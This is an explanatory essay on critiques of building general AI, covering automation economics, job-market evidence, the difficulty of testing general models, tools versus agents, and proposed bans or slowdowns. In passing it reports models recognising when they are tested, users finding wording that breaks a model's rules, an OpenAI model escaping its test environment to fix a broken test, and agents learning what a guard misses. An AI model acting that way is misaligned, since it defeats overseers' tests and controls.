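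The analogy is also a poor guide to methods. Hayes and Ford thought human conversation might always be too complex for computers, but language models learned to converse largely by imitating what people had written. This is more like Lilienthal's work with stork wings than like gluing on feathers. Developers began with human examples because those were the best available, then used reinforcement learning to go beyond them.

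Some people also doubt that imitation was ever the goal. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) argues that Hayes and Ford misread a thought experiment as a plan for a practical test. Turing first accepted chess as a test of machine intelligence, and moved to conversation because his critics dismissed chess as rule-bound. He also ruled out machines that someone had rigged to pass. Russell and Norvig say that AI researchers have put little effort into passing the test. If so, Hayes and Ford's argument counts against chatbot contests and definitions of AGI that use a person as the measure, but not against most of what AI laboratories do.

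### The Turing Trap

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, moved the argument from engineering to wages and power in *The Turing Trap* (2022). If a machine does the same things as a worker (automation), the worker is easier to replace and loses bargaining power to whoever controls the machine. If it does things that people can't (augmentation), people are still needed and can insist on a share of the gains. He calls the result of automation a trap because people who lose their bargaining power also lose the political influence they would need to change the situation.

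Brynjolfsson also thinks that augmentation creates more value than automation in the long run. If an inventor in ancient Greece had built machines that could herd sheep, make pots, weave tunics and do every other job of the time, the Greeks would have had far more leisure, but no antibiotics, aeroplanes or telephones. Most of the rise in living standards since then has come from new goods and abilities, not from making old goods with less labour.

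He thinks that companies automate too much partly because of tax. Two businesses might each make a billion dollars in profit, one with a thousand employees and the other with none. Both would pay tax on their profits, but only the first would also generate payroll taxes and income tax on wages. The tax system therefore gives entrepreneurs a reason to build the second, even though the government collects more from the first.

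Michael Jordan, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, made a related case in a 2018 essay. When his wife was pregnant, an ultrasound showed white spots around the baby's heart, and a geneticist told them that the risk of Down syndrome had risen to 1 in 20. Jordan found that the research behind this figure had used an older, lower-resolution machine. He concluded that many of the spots on the new machine were probably noise, and that other parents were having a risky follow-up test because of them. The hospital needed a system that tracked where its statistics came from and whether they still applied, and an artificial doctor would not necessarily have helped.

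Jordan also asked whether people who wanted chemical factories should have started by building an artificial chemist to design them. In 2018 the answer seemed obviously to be no. It is less obvious today, because AI systems write much of the software at the companies that make them, but Jordan is still right that someone has to identify the problem and collect the data.

Jordan also wrote "How AI Fails Us" (2021) with the economist Daron Acemoglu and five others. They object to three things, which are measuring machines by how well they compete with people, wanting them to work autonomously, and letting a small engineering elite control them. They would rather fund technology that helps people cooperate, as Wikipedia and Taiwan's online public consultations do. Only the objection to autonomy is about how a machine works. Who controls a system doesn't depend on whether it is general, since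 a company could share control of AGI widely or keep tight control of a specialised system.

Acemoglu has since put more weight on new tasks. He and Pascual Restrepo argue that automation takes tasks away from workers, and that it does the most harm when the machine is barely better than the workers were, as with supermarket self-checkouts, because it creates little extra wealth to raise demand for labour elsewhere. New kinds of work for people have the opposite effect. Acemoglu would like AI to help electricians, nurses and teachers handle problems they now have to pass on to specialists. He has also argued, with David Autor and Simon Johnson, that companies won't develop enough of this technology unless governments encourage it.

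### One machine, two uses

Suppose a firm employs 100 people, each paid $60,000 a year, to check contracts for small businesses. Each person checks 1,000 contracts a year, and the firm charges $80 per contract. The firm then pays $1 million a year for an AI system that doubles the number of contracts each person can check.

| | Before | Halve the staff | Keep everyone, charge $60 | Keep everyone, charge $50 |
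|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Contracts checked | 100,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Income | $8m | $8m | $12m | $10m |
| Pay | $6m | $3m | $6m | $6m |
| AI system | none | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| Left for the owners | $2m | $4m | $5m | $3m |

If the firm halves its staff, the owners gain $2 million a year, 50 people lose their jobs, and customers pay the same price. If it can attract twice as many contracts by charging $60, the owners do even better by keeping everyone. Existing customers save $2 million, and businesses that couldn't afford $80 can get their contracts checked. But if the price has to fall below $55 to attract that many contracts, the owners do better by cutting jobs. The owners' choice depends on how many more contracts small businesses want checked, not on the design of the machine.

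The remaining workers don't automatically earn more in any of these cases. After the cuts, 50 experienced people are looking for the same job, so the other 50 are in a poor position to ask for a raise. If the firm keeps everyone and work is plentiful, each person who leaves costs it $120,000 a year in income, so a raise is easier to win. Brynjolfsson worries about this difference in bargaining power. In Acemoglu's best case, staff would also use the time they saved to do something new, such as negotiating better contracts for their customers.

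### Centaurs and reverse centaurs

Output figures don't show what the work is like. Doctorow (2025), in *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*, contrasts a centaur, whom a machine assists, with a reverse centaur, who assists a machine. He gives himself as an example of a centaur. He wanted to quote a podcast but couldn't remember which one, so he had an AI model transcribe 30 hours of audio, searched the text, and checked the quotation against the recording.

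Doctorow's example of a reverse centaur is a freelance writer whose summer reading list, published in American newspapers, recommended books that don't exist. The writer had produced most of a 64-page supplement, which would normally take dozens of writers, editors and fact-checkers. One person could not have produced that much without AI, or checked it properly. Doctorow thinks the writer's real job was to take the blame for the mistakes.

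Doctorow makes the same point about hospitals. If radiologists checked their readings against an AI system's and looked again when the two differed, they might read 98 scans a day instead of 100 and find more tumours. But he expects AI companies to sell a different plan. In his example, a hospital fires nine-tenths of its radiologists, saves $20 million a year, pays half of that to the AI company, and has the remaining radiologists approve the system's diagnoses at a pace nobody could sustain.

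This adds to the economists' distinction, because a job can count as augmented in the statistics and still be miserable. Doctorow cares more about workers' control over their pace than about their output. The freelance writer produced an enormous amount, while the radiologists who take a second look get through fewer scans than before. In the contract firm, the same software might suit someone who can choose to check 1,500 contracts carefully and exhaust someone with a quota of 2,000.

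### Whether developers can choose to augment people

One reply is that a helper is useful largely because it is general. A tool that can only find missing signatures leaves everything else to the user, including noticing that a contract refers to a repealed law. Brynjolfsson himself observes that narrow systems have trouble when something unexpected happens, and that a literally general machine would not be human-like. His objection is therefore to aiming for a substitute person, and it is compatible with building a very general assistant.

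A general model that can only augment people is also hard to build. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that people using its Claude app handed over whole tasks about half the time and worked through them with the model the rest of the time. Businesses that connected the same family of models to their own software handed over tasks in about 77% of their use.

Developers still influence how people use a model. They choose whether to test how well a person does with its help or only how well it does alone, and whether to design it to show its evidence or just give a finished answer. But once a model can do a whole job unaided, the employer decides whether to keep the worker, so taxes, labour law and unions probably matter more than the research goal.

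Gonçalves goes further and calls the distinction between automation and augmentation vague and undertested. The nineteenth-century knitting frame augmented its operator, who could make far more than a craftsman working by hand, but it also put several other people out of work. Brynjolfsson's example of augmentation is Amazon, whose founder reinvented bookselling instead of putting robot cashiers in shops. Gonçalves asks how much bargaining power Amazon's subcontracted workers have, and how anyone can know that the skills a machine augments today will not be obsolete soon.

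These are strong objections to treating augmentation as a property of a machine. They are weaker objections to asking who gains from a particular use of the machine, a question that evidence can sometimes answer.

### Evidence about jobs

The most convincing studies compare people who have an AI tool with similar people who don't. In a study published in 2025, Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond examined about 5,000 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Novices improved much more, and the most experienced agents gained little. The staged introduction makes it very likely that the assistant caused the improvement. But the data are from 2020 and 2021, and they show how the tool affected people who already had jobs, not how many people the company later hired.

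In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial, which gives stronger evidence of cause, and found that AI tools made 16 experienced programmers 19% slower, though the programmers believed the tools had made them 20% faster. AI systems have improved so much since then that the slowdown is weak evidence about today's tools, but the programmers' mistake is a good reason not to rely on workers' own estimates.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 AI-exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. They found almost no difference through 2024 between workers who had adopted chatbots and those who had not, and their estimates rule out average effects larger than about 1%. This is fairly strong evidence that early chatbots had little effect on pay and hours, but agents that can complete a day's work arrived later.

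Young Americans seem to have fared worse. In August 2025 Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen analysed payroll records covering millions of workers. Since late 2022, employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work, while employment of older people in the same occupations had held up. The fall was concentrated in jobs where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. The researchers compared workers within the same firms, so a firm's general troubles can't explain the result. But higher interest rates or excessive hiring during the pandemic may have hurt exposed occupations such as programming more than others. The pattern held when the researchers left out technology companies, which makes those explanations less likely but doesn't rule them out.

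These findings don't contradict the customer-support study. An assistant that lets a novice perform like someone with much more experience helps that novice, but the company may then need fewer new hires to do the same amount of work.

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected from its pre-pandemic trend, according to Axios. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from hires that companies never made, not from layoffs, and the report names AI as a possible cause.

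The numbers are large, but this kind of comparison is the weakest at identifying the cause. A gap between employment and its old trend reflects everything that has changed since the pandemic, such as interest rates, the movement of work abroad, and companies' views about how many managers they need. The timing also doesn't fit a simple AI explanation well, because in April 2023 ChatGPT was less than five months old and few companies had reorganised any work around it. AI could still explain why white-collar hiring did not recover later. To test that, researchers would need to compare hiring at companies that adopted AI agents early with hiring at similar companies that didn't.

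## The engineering case for systems built for a stated purpose

Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the philosopher Émile Torres object to AGI on engineering grounds. They argue that no one can test whether a machine is safe until someone has said what it is for, and that a machine meant to do everything has no specific purpose to test it against. In their 2024 paper *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which Jaiswal (2025) summarises in a work of the same name, they write that "one cannot design appropriate tests" to determine which jobs such a system is fit for.

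Their argument doesn't depend on AGI being possible, because it is about existing products that companies advertise as steps toward it. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* describes one example, Galactica, a language model that Meta offered in 2022 for summarising academic papers, solving mathematical problems and more. Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days because it had given users authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects from crushed glass to antisemitism.

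Most of the paper is about why people want AGI. Gebru and Torres group seven overlapping movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace the group to twentieth-century eugenics through transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru says she was surprised by how direct the link seemed when she read Goertzel's early work on AGI.

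Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, replies that the label treats people who disagree as a single bloc. For instance, Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks delay will lead to deaths. Brennan accepts that the two share assumptions outsiders may miss. This dispute over history doesn't affect whether engineers can test a general machine.

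### From purpose to approval

Before engineers put a dangerous machine into use, they usually state its purpose, specify the conditions it must work in, test it under those conditions, and ask someone with authority to approve it. An inspector can test whether a lift's brake holds with a 750 kg load, but the result is meaningful only because the designer specified a maximum load of 600 kg.

| Step | Passenger lift | New drug | General chatbot |
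|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Carry people between floors | Treat a particular disease | Help with whatever the user asks |
| Conditions | A maximum load and speed | A dose and a type of patient | Any subject, in many languages |
| Tests | Overload it, cut the power | Compare patients who take it with patients who don't | Try the tasks that the developer thought of |
| Approval | An inspector certifies it | A regulator licenses it for that disease | Usually the developer decides |

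Gebru learned this way of working as a circuit designer. In The Markup's *Building Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2022), she explains that the datasheet for an electronic component may list it as suitable for railways but not for life support, based on particular tests. She and her colleagues proposed similar datasheets for training data and models. Large developers now publish long reports with each major model, but unlike a component's datasheet, these rarely link each permitted use to the tests that support it.

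European lawmakers ran into the same difficulty. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law sorted systems mainly by their intended purpose, with strict rules for uses such as hiring. ChatGPT, which was released after the proposal, had no particular purpose, and the final law of 2024 included separate rules for general-purpose models.

In *Frugal AI*, Gebru (2026) adds an analogy with transport, where nobody tries to design one vehicle to carry a single person, a hundred people or a helicopter, by land and by sea. This is partly because each extra job adds weight and makes the vehicle worse at the others. That reason applies poorly to AI, because training on one task often helps with the next. But designers also cannot choose a vehicle's brakes without knowing its load, and the problem of designing for an unknown use does apply to AI.

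### The rule of three

If a system fails on a fraction p of its tasks, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 3/n, this chance is about 5%, so passing all n tests supports a failure rate below about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Tests without a failure | Failure rate they support |
|---|---|
| 300 | Below 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | Below 1 in 1,000 |
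| 3 million | Below 1 in a million |

These tests take little human time when a computer can mark the answers. If an expert needs five minutes to judge each one, three million tests take 250,000 hours, or about 140 years of full-time work.

If testers can draw tasks at random from those people will really bring, three million successes support the same overall failure rate whether the system does one job or a thousand. But the overall rate can hide failures in rare jobs. Suppose one request in 10,000 is about the dose of a medicine for a baby. A random sample of three million requests contains about 300 of these, enough to support only a failure rate below 1 in 100 for that job. Showing that the system gives a wrong dose less than once in a million times would take three million questions about babies' doses, and showing the same for a thousand rare uses would take three billion.

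Testers also can't sample uses that people haven't thought of yet, and a new version of the model may need to be tested again. Unlike the wind acting on a bridge, some users deliberately look for failures, searching for wording that will get a model to break its rules. Once someone finds such wording, a failure that came up once in a million random requests can happen every time. Developers have also found that some models can recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in tests may not carry over to ordinary use.

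However, engineers seldom certify anything important by trials alone. Aviation regulators want any failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion flight hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years. Manufacturers rely on backup systems instead. If three independent systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, and any one of them can keep the aeroplane flying, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Engineers also use physics to predict results they haven't tested, since a bridge that holds 40 tonnes will hold 30.

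Nobody has a theory like this for predicting a language model's performance on untested tasks from its performance on tested ones. A model may prove a hard theorem and then get something simple wrong, and a backup copy would probably make the same mistake. The lack of a theory is arguably a bigger obstacle than the number of uses, and it affects specialised neural networks too. A tumour detector trained on images from one scanner may fail on images from another. But a hospital can test the detector on each of its scanners, whereas nobody can list everything that people will ask a chatbot.

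### General machines that engineers already manage

One reply to Gebru and Torres is that computers are general-purpose machines, and engineers have put them in aircraft and pacemakers for decades. They test each program for its specific purpose, on hardware that follows an exact specification.

In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium chip got some divisions slightly wrong. Intel estimated that the fault affected about one random division in nine billion, and it cost the company $475 million. Nobody could dispute that it was a fault, because every division has one right answer. A chip has unlimited uses, but its designers promise only a limited set of behaviours. No such specification exists for how a language model should answer someone who asks whether to leave their husband.

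People are general too, and we let them drive after a test of well under an hour. By the rule of three, an hour of driving without a crash shows, with 95% confidence, only that the driver averages fewer than about three crashes an hour. The test works because we have a century of experience with people who passed similar tests, and because new drivers are much like earlier ones. A new AI model has no such record, and every copy of it would share any dangerous flaw.

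A more practical reply is to confine a general model to uses that someone has tested. A hospital might use one only to summarise discharge letters, after checking 3,000 of its summaries against the originals. If the hospital found no serious errors, it could be fairly confident that the model makes them in fewer than 1 in 1,000 summaries of similar letters. The hospital would then have followed the same four steps as the lift designer, with the general model as a component. This seems to answer Gebru and Torres for that hospital, but not for a company that offers the same model to the public for any purpose.

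Restricting a system to a stated purpose can also fail. In 2023 a user got the chatbot on a California car dealer's website to agree to sell a new Chevrolet for one dollar. Drug approval has a similar weakness, since doctors in the United States write roughly a fifth of prescriptions for uses that the regulator hasn't approved.

Gebru's own example of the harm done by general models is Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system, which doctors have used to transcribe their conversations with patients. Whisper sometimes invents whole sentences, and if nobody keeps the recording, nobody can check the transcript. Older speech recognition made mistakes, she says, but didn't make up passages. However, turning speech into writing is a well-defined task, so Whisper's failures can be measured. In 2024 Allison Koenecke and colleagues ran thousands of recordings through it and found invented phrases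 or sentences in about 1% of the transcripts. Whisper is therefore better evidence that a flexible method can bring new kinds of error than that such a method can't be tested.

Even with drugs, regulators rely on monitoring after release as well as testing before it. A large trial might include 3,000 patients, so a side effect that none of them suffers could still affect nearly one patient in 1,000. Regulators approve the drug anyway and collect reports afterwards. Popular AI models pass three million uses very quickly, and those uses would be excellent evidence if someone were able to notice the failures.

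Outside inspection of AI companies has also grown. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that let it redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. These evaluators can find problems that the companies missed, but unlike a bank regulator, they can't order a company to stop, so the fourth step, approval, is still up to the developer.

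### Proposals to build tools instead

If AGI's problem is its open-ended purpose, engineers could try to get the same benefits from systems with narrower purposes. Gebru's example is Te Hiku Media, a New Zealand organisation that collects recordings to help revive the Māori language and builds tools only for that language. She would like small groups like this to share data and offer their tools through a common interface, so that a customer could get tools for Ethiopian and Ghanaian languages in one place.

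Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed something similar on a much larger scale in a 2019 report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He starts from how people already build software, as many services that each do a particular task. A drug company might use one service to propose molecules, another to predict which are toxic, and a third to plan experiments. If it needed a service that didn't exist, it could ask a service that develops services. Drexler argues that together they could do anything an AGI could, including AI research, without any single system that pursues its own long-term goals. He treats learning as another capability that services can provide, and argues that a system doesn't have to modify itself to add a capability.

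A stated purpose gives testers something to check, but a system made of reliable parts can still be unreliable. Suppose 1% of the drugs that one service proposes are poisonous, and a second service that screens for toxicity misses 1% of poisons. If the errors are independent, one proposal in 10,000 is a poison that gets through. If both services learned from the same flawed data and miss the same poisons, it could be as many as one in 100. Shared errors are more likely now than Drexler's account suggests, because one general model often fills many of the roles that he gave to separate services.

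Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, wants to prevent AGI, which he defines as a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He does not object to generality by itself. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep The Future Human*, he says the least worrying systems have only one of the three properties, such as a bot that bids in auctions, a small language model, or AlphaGo. He says systems with two need a lot of care. He accepts that tools can be dangerous, comparing a tool to a chainsaw and AGI to a pet tiger.

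Aguirre also wants autonomous systems to come with guarantees, meaning a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. He hopes the most important properties can be proved mathematically, which would avoid the need for millions of trials. Engineers can already prove simple properties of short programs, and the very long proofs that AI systems now write make the idea more realistic than it was in 2025. But a proof needs an exact statement. "This program stops when an operator presses the button" can be made exact, but nobody has managed to do this for "This model never gives harmful advice", and it may be impossible.

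Aguirre (2025) proposes, among other measures, greater liability for developers, safety standards and hard limits on computing power, including a ceiling of 10²⁷ operations for training a model. That ceiling now looks too high to be effective. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that the company had trained most of the models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, a tenth of the proposed limit.

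Yoshua Bengio has proposed an AI system without autonomy, called Scientist AI. He and his colleagues described it in a 2025 paper, and he founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it. One part of the system would generate theories to explain the data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, with honest estimates of its uncertainty. A language model learns to continue text much as a person would, and may pick up people's motives. Scientist AI would instead treat what people write as evidence to explain. If someone wrote that a drug was safe, for example, it would consider possible explanations for the claim, including that the writer was selling the drug.

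Bengio would also use such a system to guard other AI systems, by estimating the chance that an agent's next action will cause harm and blocking the action if the chance is too high. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, 100 of them harmful, and the guard blocks 99% of the harmful ones and 1% of the rest. It blocks 99 harmful actions and about 10,000 harmless ones. Losing 1% of the agent's work may be acceptable, but one harmful action still gets through, and more will if the agent learns what the guard misses.

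### Why tools tend to become agents

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran a charity evaluator, used Google Maps as an example of a tool. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive the car. The two differ only in this last step, which users can often add themselves. In March 2023, for example, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, a programmer published Auto-GPT, free software that ran the model in a loop so it could pursue a goal on its own.

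Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition pushes everyone toward AI that acts without waiting for human decisions. If a person's decisions take up half the time in a trading system, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the system's speed. As the machine improves, the person becomes the main source of delay and eventually of mistakes too. In chess tournaments where people could consult computers, grandmasters at first chose the moves and used the machine to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked among the machine's suggestions, and by about 2007 they were often losing games by interfering.

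Branwen also thinks that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose which data to learn from, run experiments and decide how long to think. He argues that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, since it can choose to do nothing but answer questions. That is true of an ideal agent that has learned when not to act. Advocates of tools doubt that anyone can reliably train such an agent, so his argument assumes the point in dispute when applied to safety.

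Events have mostly gone the way he expected. The leading companies now sell agents, and the best mathematical results came from systems that could run programs and check their own proofs. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that training AIs to be effective tends to make them take initiative, whether or not developers want it. Its example is an OpenAI model that got out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

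The economic gain from building agents may be very large. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2025), compares a simulated economy that uses AI only to assist people with one in which agents can replace them. The second grew 3.8 percentage points faster per year on average, and its output in 2045 was three to four times as large, according to the report's summary. A few simulations with explosive growth raise those averages, since the median advantage was 2.6 points, which would compound to about 1.7 times the output over 20 years. The model also assumes that agents are safe and that growth in the first economy depends on the number of people. The report therefore gives a rough idea of the economic incentive to build agents, but doesn't show whether they should be built.

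Regulation can override competitive pressure, as Branwen accepts. Airlines would save money by flying with one pilot, but aviation regulators still require two on large airliners, and in 2025 the European regulator concluded that nobody had yet shown that flying with one is as safe. The rule works because it applies to every airline and inspectors can count pilots. A rule that limited companies to tools would need to be equally easy to check, but a tool and an agent can contain exactly the same model.

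### Refusing the goal or slowing down

Aguirre wants governments to keep AGI off limits until someone can guarantee control over it. Several heads of AI companies would rather approach it, or go beyond it, more slowly. A ban requires lawmakers to define what they are banning, while going slowly requires someone to decide when it is safe to continue.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award, signed it. The proposed ban would not cover AGI, so a company could build a machine as capable as a person in every field without violating it.

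In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would also pause the development of advanced AI, create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence and outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits. The magazine *Reason* objected that outlawing these traits would criminalise today's AI. But a list of precursors is hard to avoid, because a law that applied only once superintelligence existed would come too late. In November Casar prioritised a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

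Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general pause. The legislation he outlined in November 2026 would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. It would also make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That wait is shorter than the 3.6 months METR estimates it takes AI time horizons to double. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would let the leading companies shape the rules in their own favour. Gebru and Torres distrust such companies for nearly the opposite reason. According to Jaiswal, they think talk of catastrophic risk lets a company pose as humanity's protector while it releases unsafe products.

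On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They suggested setting the limits by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Kaplan replied four days later that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more capable without making it better at predicting text.

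Under any standard, someone has to judge whether the safeguards are adequate, and Gebru and Torres argue that no one can test a machine for everything. But examiners can ask narrower questions, such as whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon or copy itself to another computer. Like a lift, these tests have a stated purpose and conditions. If the answer is no, that is fairly reassuring, because a model that can't do something won't do it by accident, although testers who give up too early may underestimate the model. If the answer is yes, examiners again need millions of trials to show that the model won't use the ability, or that the safeguards will stop it, however people prompt it and whatever job it is doing.

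## Whether more intelligence would deliver the promised benefits

Many supporters of AGI expect it to bring cures for most diseases and much faster economic growth. Even if a company built AGI and showed that it was safe, some critics think these benefits would mostly not appear, because progress in medicine and industry usually depends on something other than more intelligence, such as trial results, factories or permits.

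Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at the Yale School of Management, made this case in an autumn 2026 Bloomberg column, which The Korea Times also ran as *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*. He thinks people who expect AI to cure cancer and people who expect it to destroy the world both wrongly assume that anyone clever enough can do anything. He supports this with two analogies.

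### Los Alamos and the uranium plants

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has described future AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Mukunda replies that the United States already tried something similar at Los Alamos, where physicists such as Robert Oppenheimer and Richard Feynman designed the atomic bomb. The laboratory accounted for only 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost, while 80% went to plants that made uranium and plutonium.

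Mukunda's figures are accurate. They come from the historian Alex Wellerstein's *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013), which took the costs from an older study. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists the same amounts.

| Part of the project | Cost to the end of 1945 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (mostly uranium) | $1,188m | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington (plutonium) | $390m | 21% |
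| Los Alamos | $74m | 4% |
| Other research and development | $70m | 4% |
| Everything else | $167m | 9% |

Research also took place outside Los Alamos. Including the separate research budget and a laboratory at Oak Ridge raises the share to about 9%.

Work that accounts for a small share of the cost can still be essential. Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that there would have been no bomb without scientists, and also none "if there had been only scientists". Wellerstein's comparison with Germany supports Mukunda's argument better than the costs do. German scientists' understanding was not too far behind, but Germany never came close to building the industry a bomb required, and it got nowhere near making one.

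However, the amount of industry a bomb required depended partly on how good the science was. After the first test, Oppenheimer suggested taking the uranium out of the inefficient Hiroshima bomb and using it to make several bombs of a newer type. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, refused to avoid a delay. The project had also tried centrifuges and given up on them, but engineers later developed ones that enrich uranium with about a fiftieth of the electricity that the project's most expensive plant needed. Better ideas could therefore have made the plants much cheaper, but they took years to develop.

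### Langley and the Wrights

Mukunda's other analogy is about Samuel Langley, the secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, who had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers'. Langley wanted an aeroplane that was stable by itself. His design worked as a small model, but the full-sized version fell into the Potomac River in 1903. The Wrights made bicycles and knew that a rider keeps an unstable machine upright by constantly correcting it. They built an aeroplane that a pilot could correct in the same way.

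Mukunda concludes that intelligence is most useful where feedback is quick and clear. Weather forecasters find out within days whether they were right, but cancer researchers may wait years. He expects AI to solve the problems with fast feedback first, leaving those where extra intelligence helps less. This fits the record so far, as AI has advanced furthest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer.

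But Langley's advantages were money and horsepower, not intelligence. He lost to a better method despite having greater resources, which is nearly the opposite of the point about Los Alamos. The two analogies are compatible only if different projects lack different things, as when the bomb makers were short of enriched uranium and the early aviators didn't know enough about how to control an aircraft.

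The Wrights also got feedback faster by using a wind tunnel, where they could test far more wings than on gliders. If an AI system could find a faster way to test cancer drugs, slow feedback would be less of an obstacle than Mukunda suggests.

He also argues that discoveries get harder over time. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This is evidence that returns are shrinking, but also that a shortage of researchers limits progress, because chips kept improving only while companies kept hiring more researchers. A machine that could do their work would be very valuable in that field. Particle physics is a better example for Mukunda's argument. Amodei himself has observed that physicists already have plenty of theories and lack the accelerator data to choose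 between them.

### How much faster a drug could arrive

In 1967 the computer scientist Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as the other parts allow:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the total time taken by the part being sped up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If thinking takes 20% of the time needed to develop a drug, and AI makes it infinitely fast, p/s is zero and the whole process becomes 1/0.8, or 1.25, times faster.

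Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with two spent on thinking, six on trials in people, and two on everything else, such as animal tests, manufacturing and the regulator's review.

| | Thinking | Trials | Everything else | Total | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 2 years | 6 years | 2 years | 10 years | 1 |
| Instant thinking | 0 | 6 years | 2 years | 8 years | 1.25 |
| Trials also take half as long | 0 | 3 years | 2 years | 5 years | 2 |
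| No trials at all | 0 | 0 | 2 years | 2 years | 5 |

Design can take up very little of the time needed to develop a vaccine, as it did with the first covid vaccines. Thanks to many years of earlier research, Moderna settled on its vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020. The American regulator authorised it in December, and nearly all of the time in between was spent on testing and production. Testing still took much less time than usual, because governments paid companies to overlap the stages and to manufacture doses before the results came in. The virus was also so common that the trials quickly had enough infections to compare the vaccine with a placebo.

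Better thinking can shorten a trial by producing a better drug. Suppose 40% of patients die without treatment. A trial needs about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual standard of evidence, a drug that cuts the death rate to 36%. For a drug that cuts it to 20%, the trial needs about 80 in each group.

Very small trials are bad at finding side effects, though. By the rule of three, if none of 80 patients suffers a particular side effect, it could still affect nearly 4% of people who take the drug. A larger effect also can't do much to shorten the wait for results in a disease that progresses over ten years.

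Researchers can sometimes avoid the wait by measuring something that changes sooner. Doctors can judge an HIV drug within months from the amount of virus in the blood, without waiting to see who develops AIDS. But such measures can mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, which seemed likely to save lives, until a trial found that two of the drugs increased deaths. To replace trials altogether, a machine would have to predict a new drug's effects about as reliably as engineers predict the load on a bridge. That would take new data as well as better reasoning, because biologists don't yet know enough about what the drug would encounter in the body.

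The table also leaves out drugs that fail. About nine in ten that enter human trials never reach patients. If better thinking raised the success rate from 10% to 20%, the same trials would produce twice as many drugs, although none would arrive sooner. Mukunda accepts that intelligence might improve the success rate, and this could matter more than the extra speed.

### Amodei's case for optimism

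In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei thinks that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years, and that cancer deaths could fall by 95% or more. In the example above, speeding up drug development tenfold would mean fitting the whole process into one year, including manufacturing and the regulator's review.

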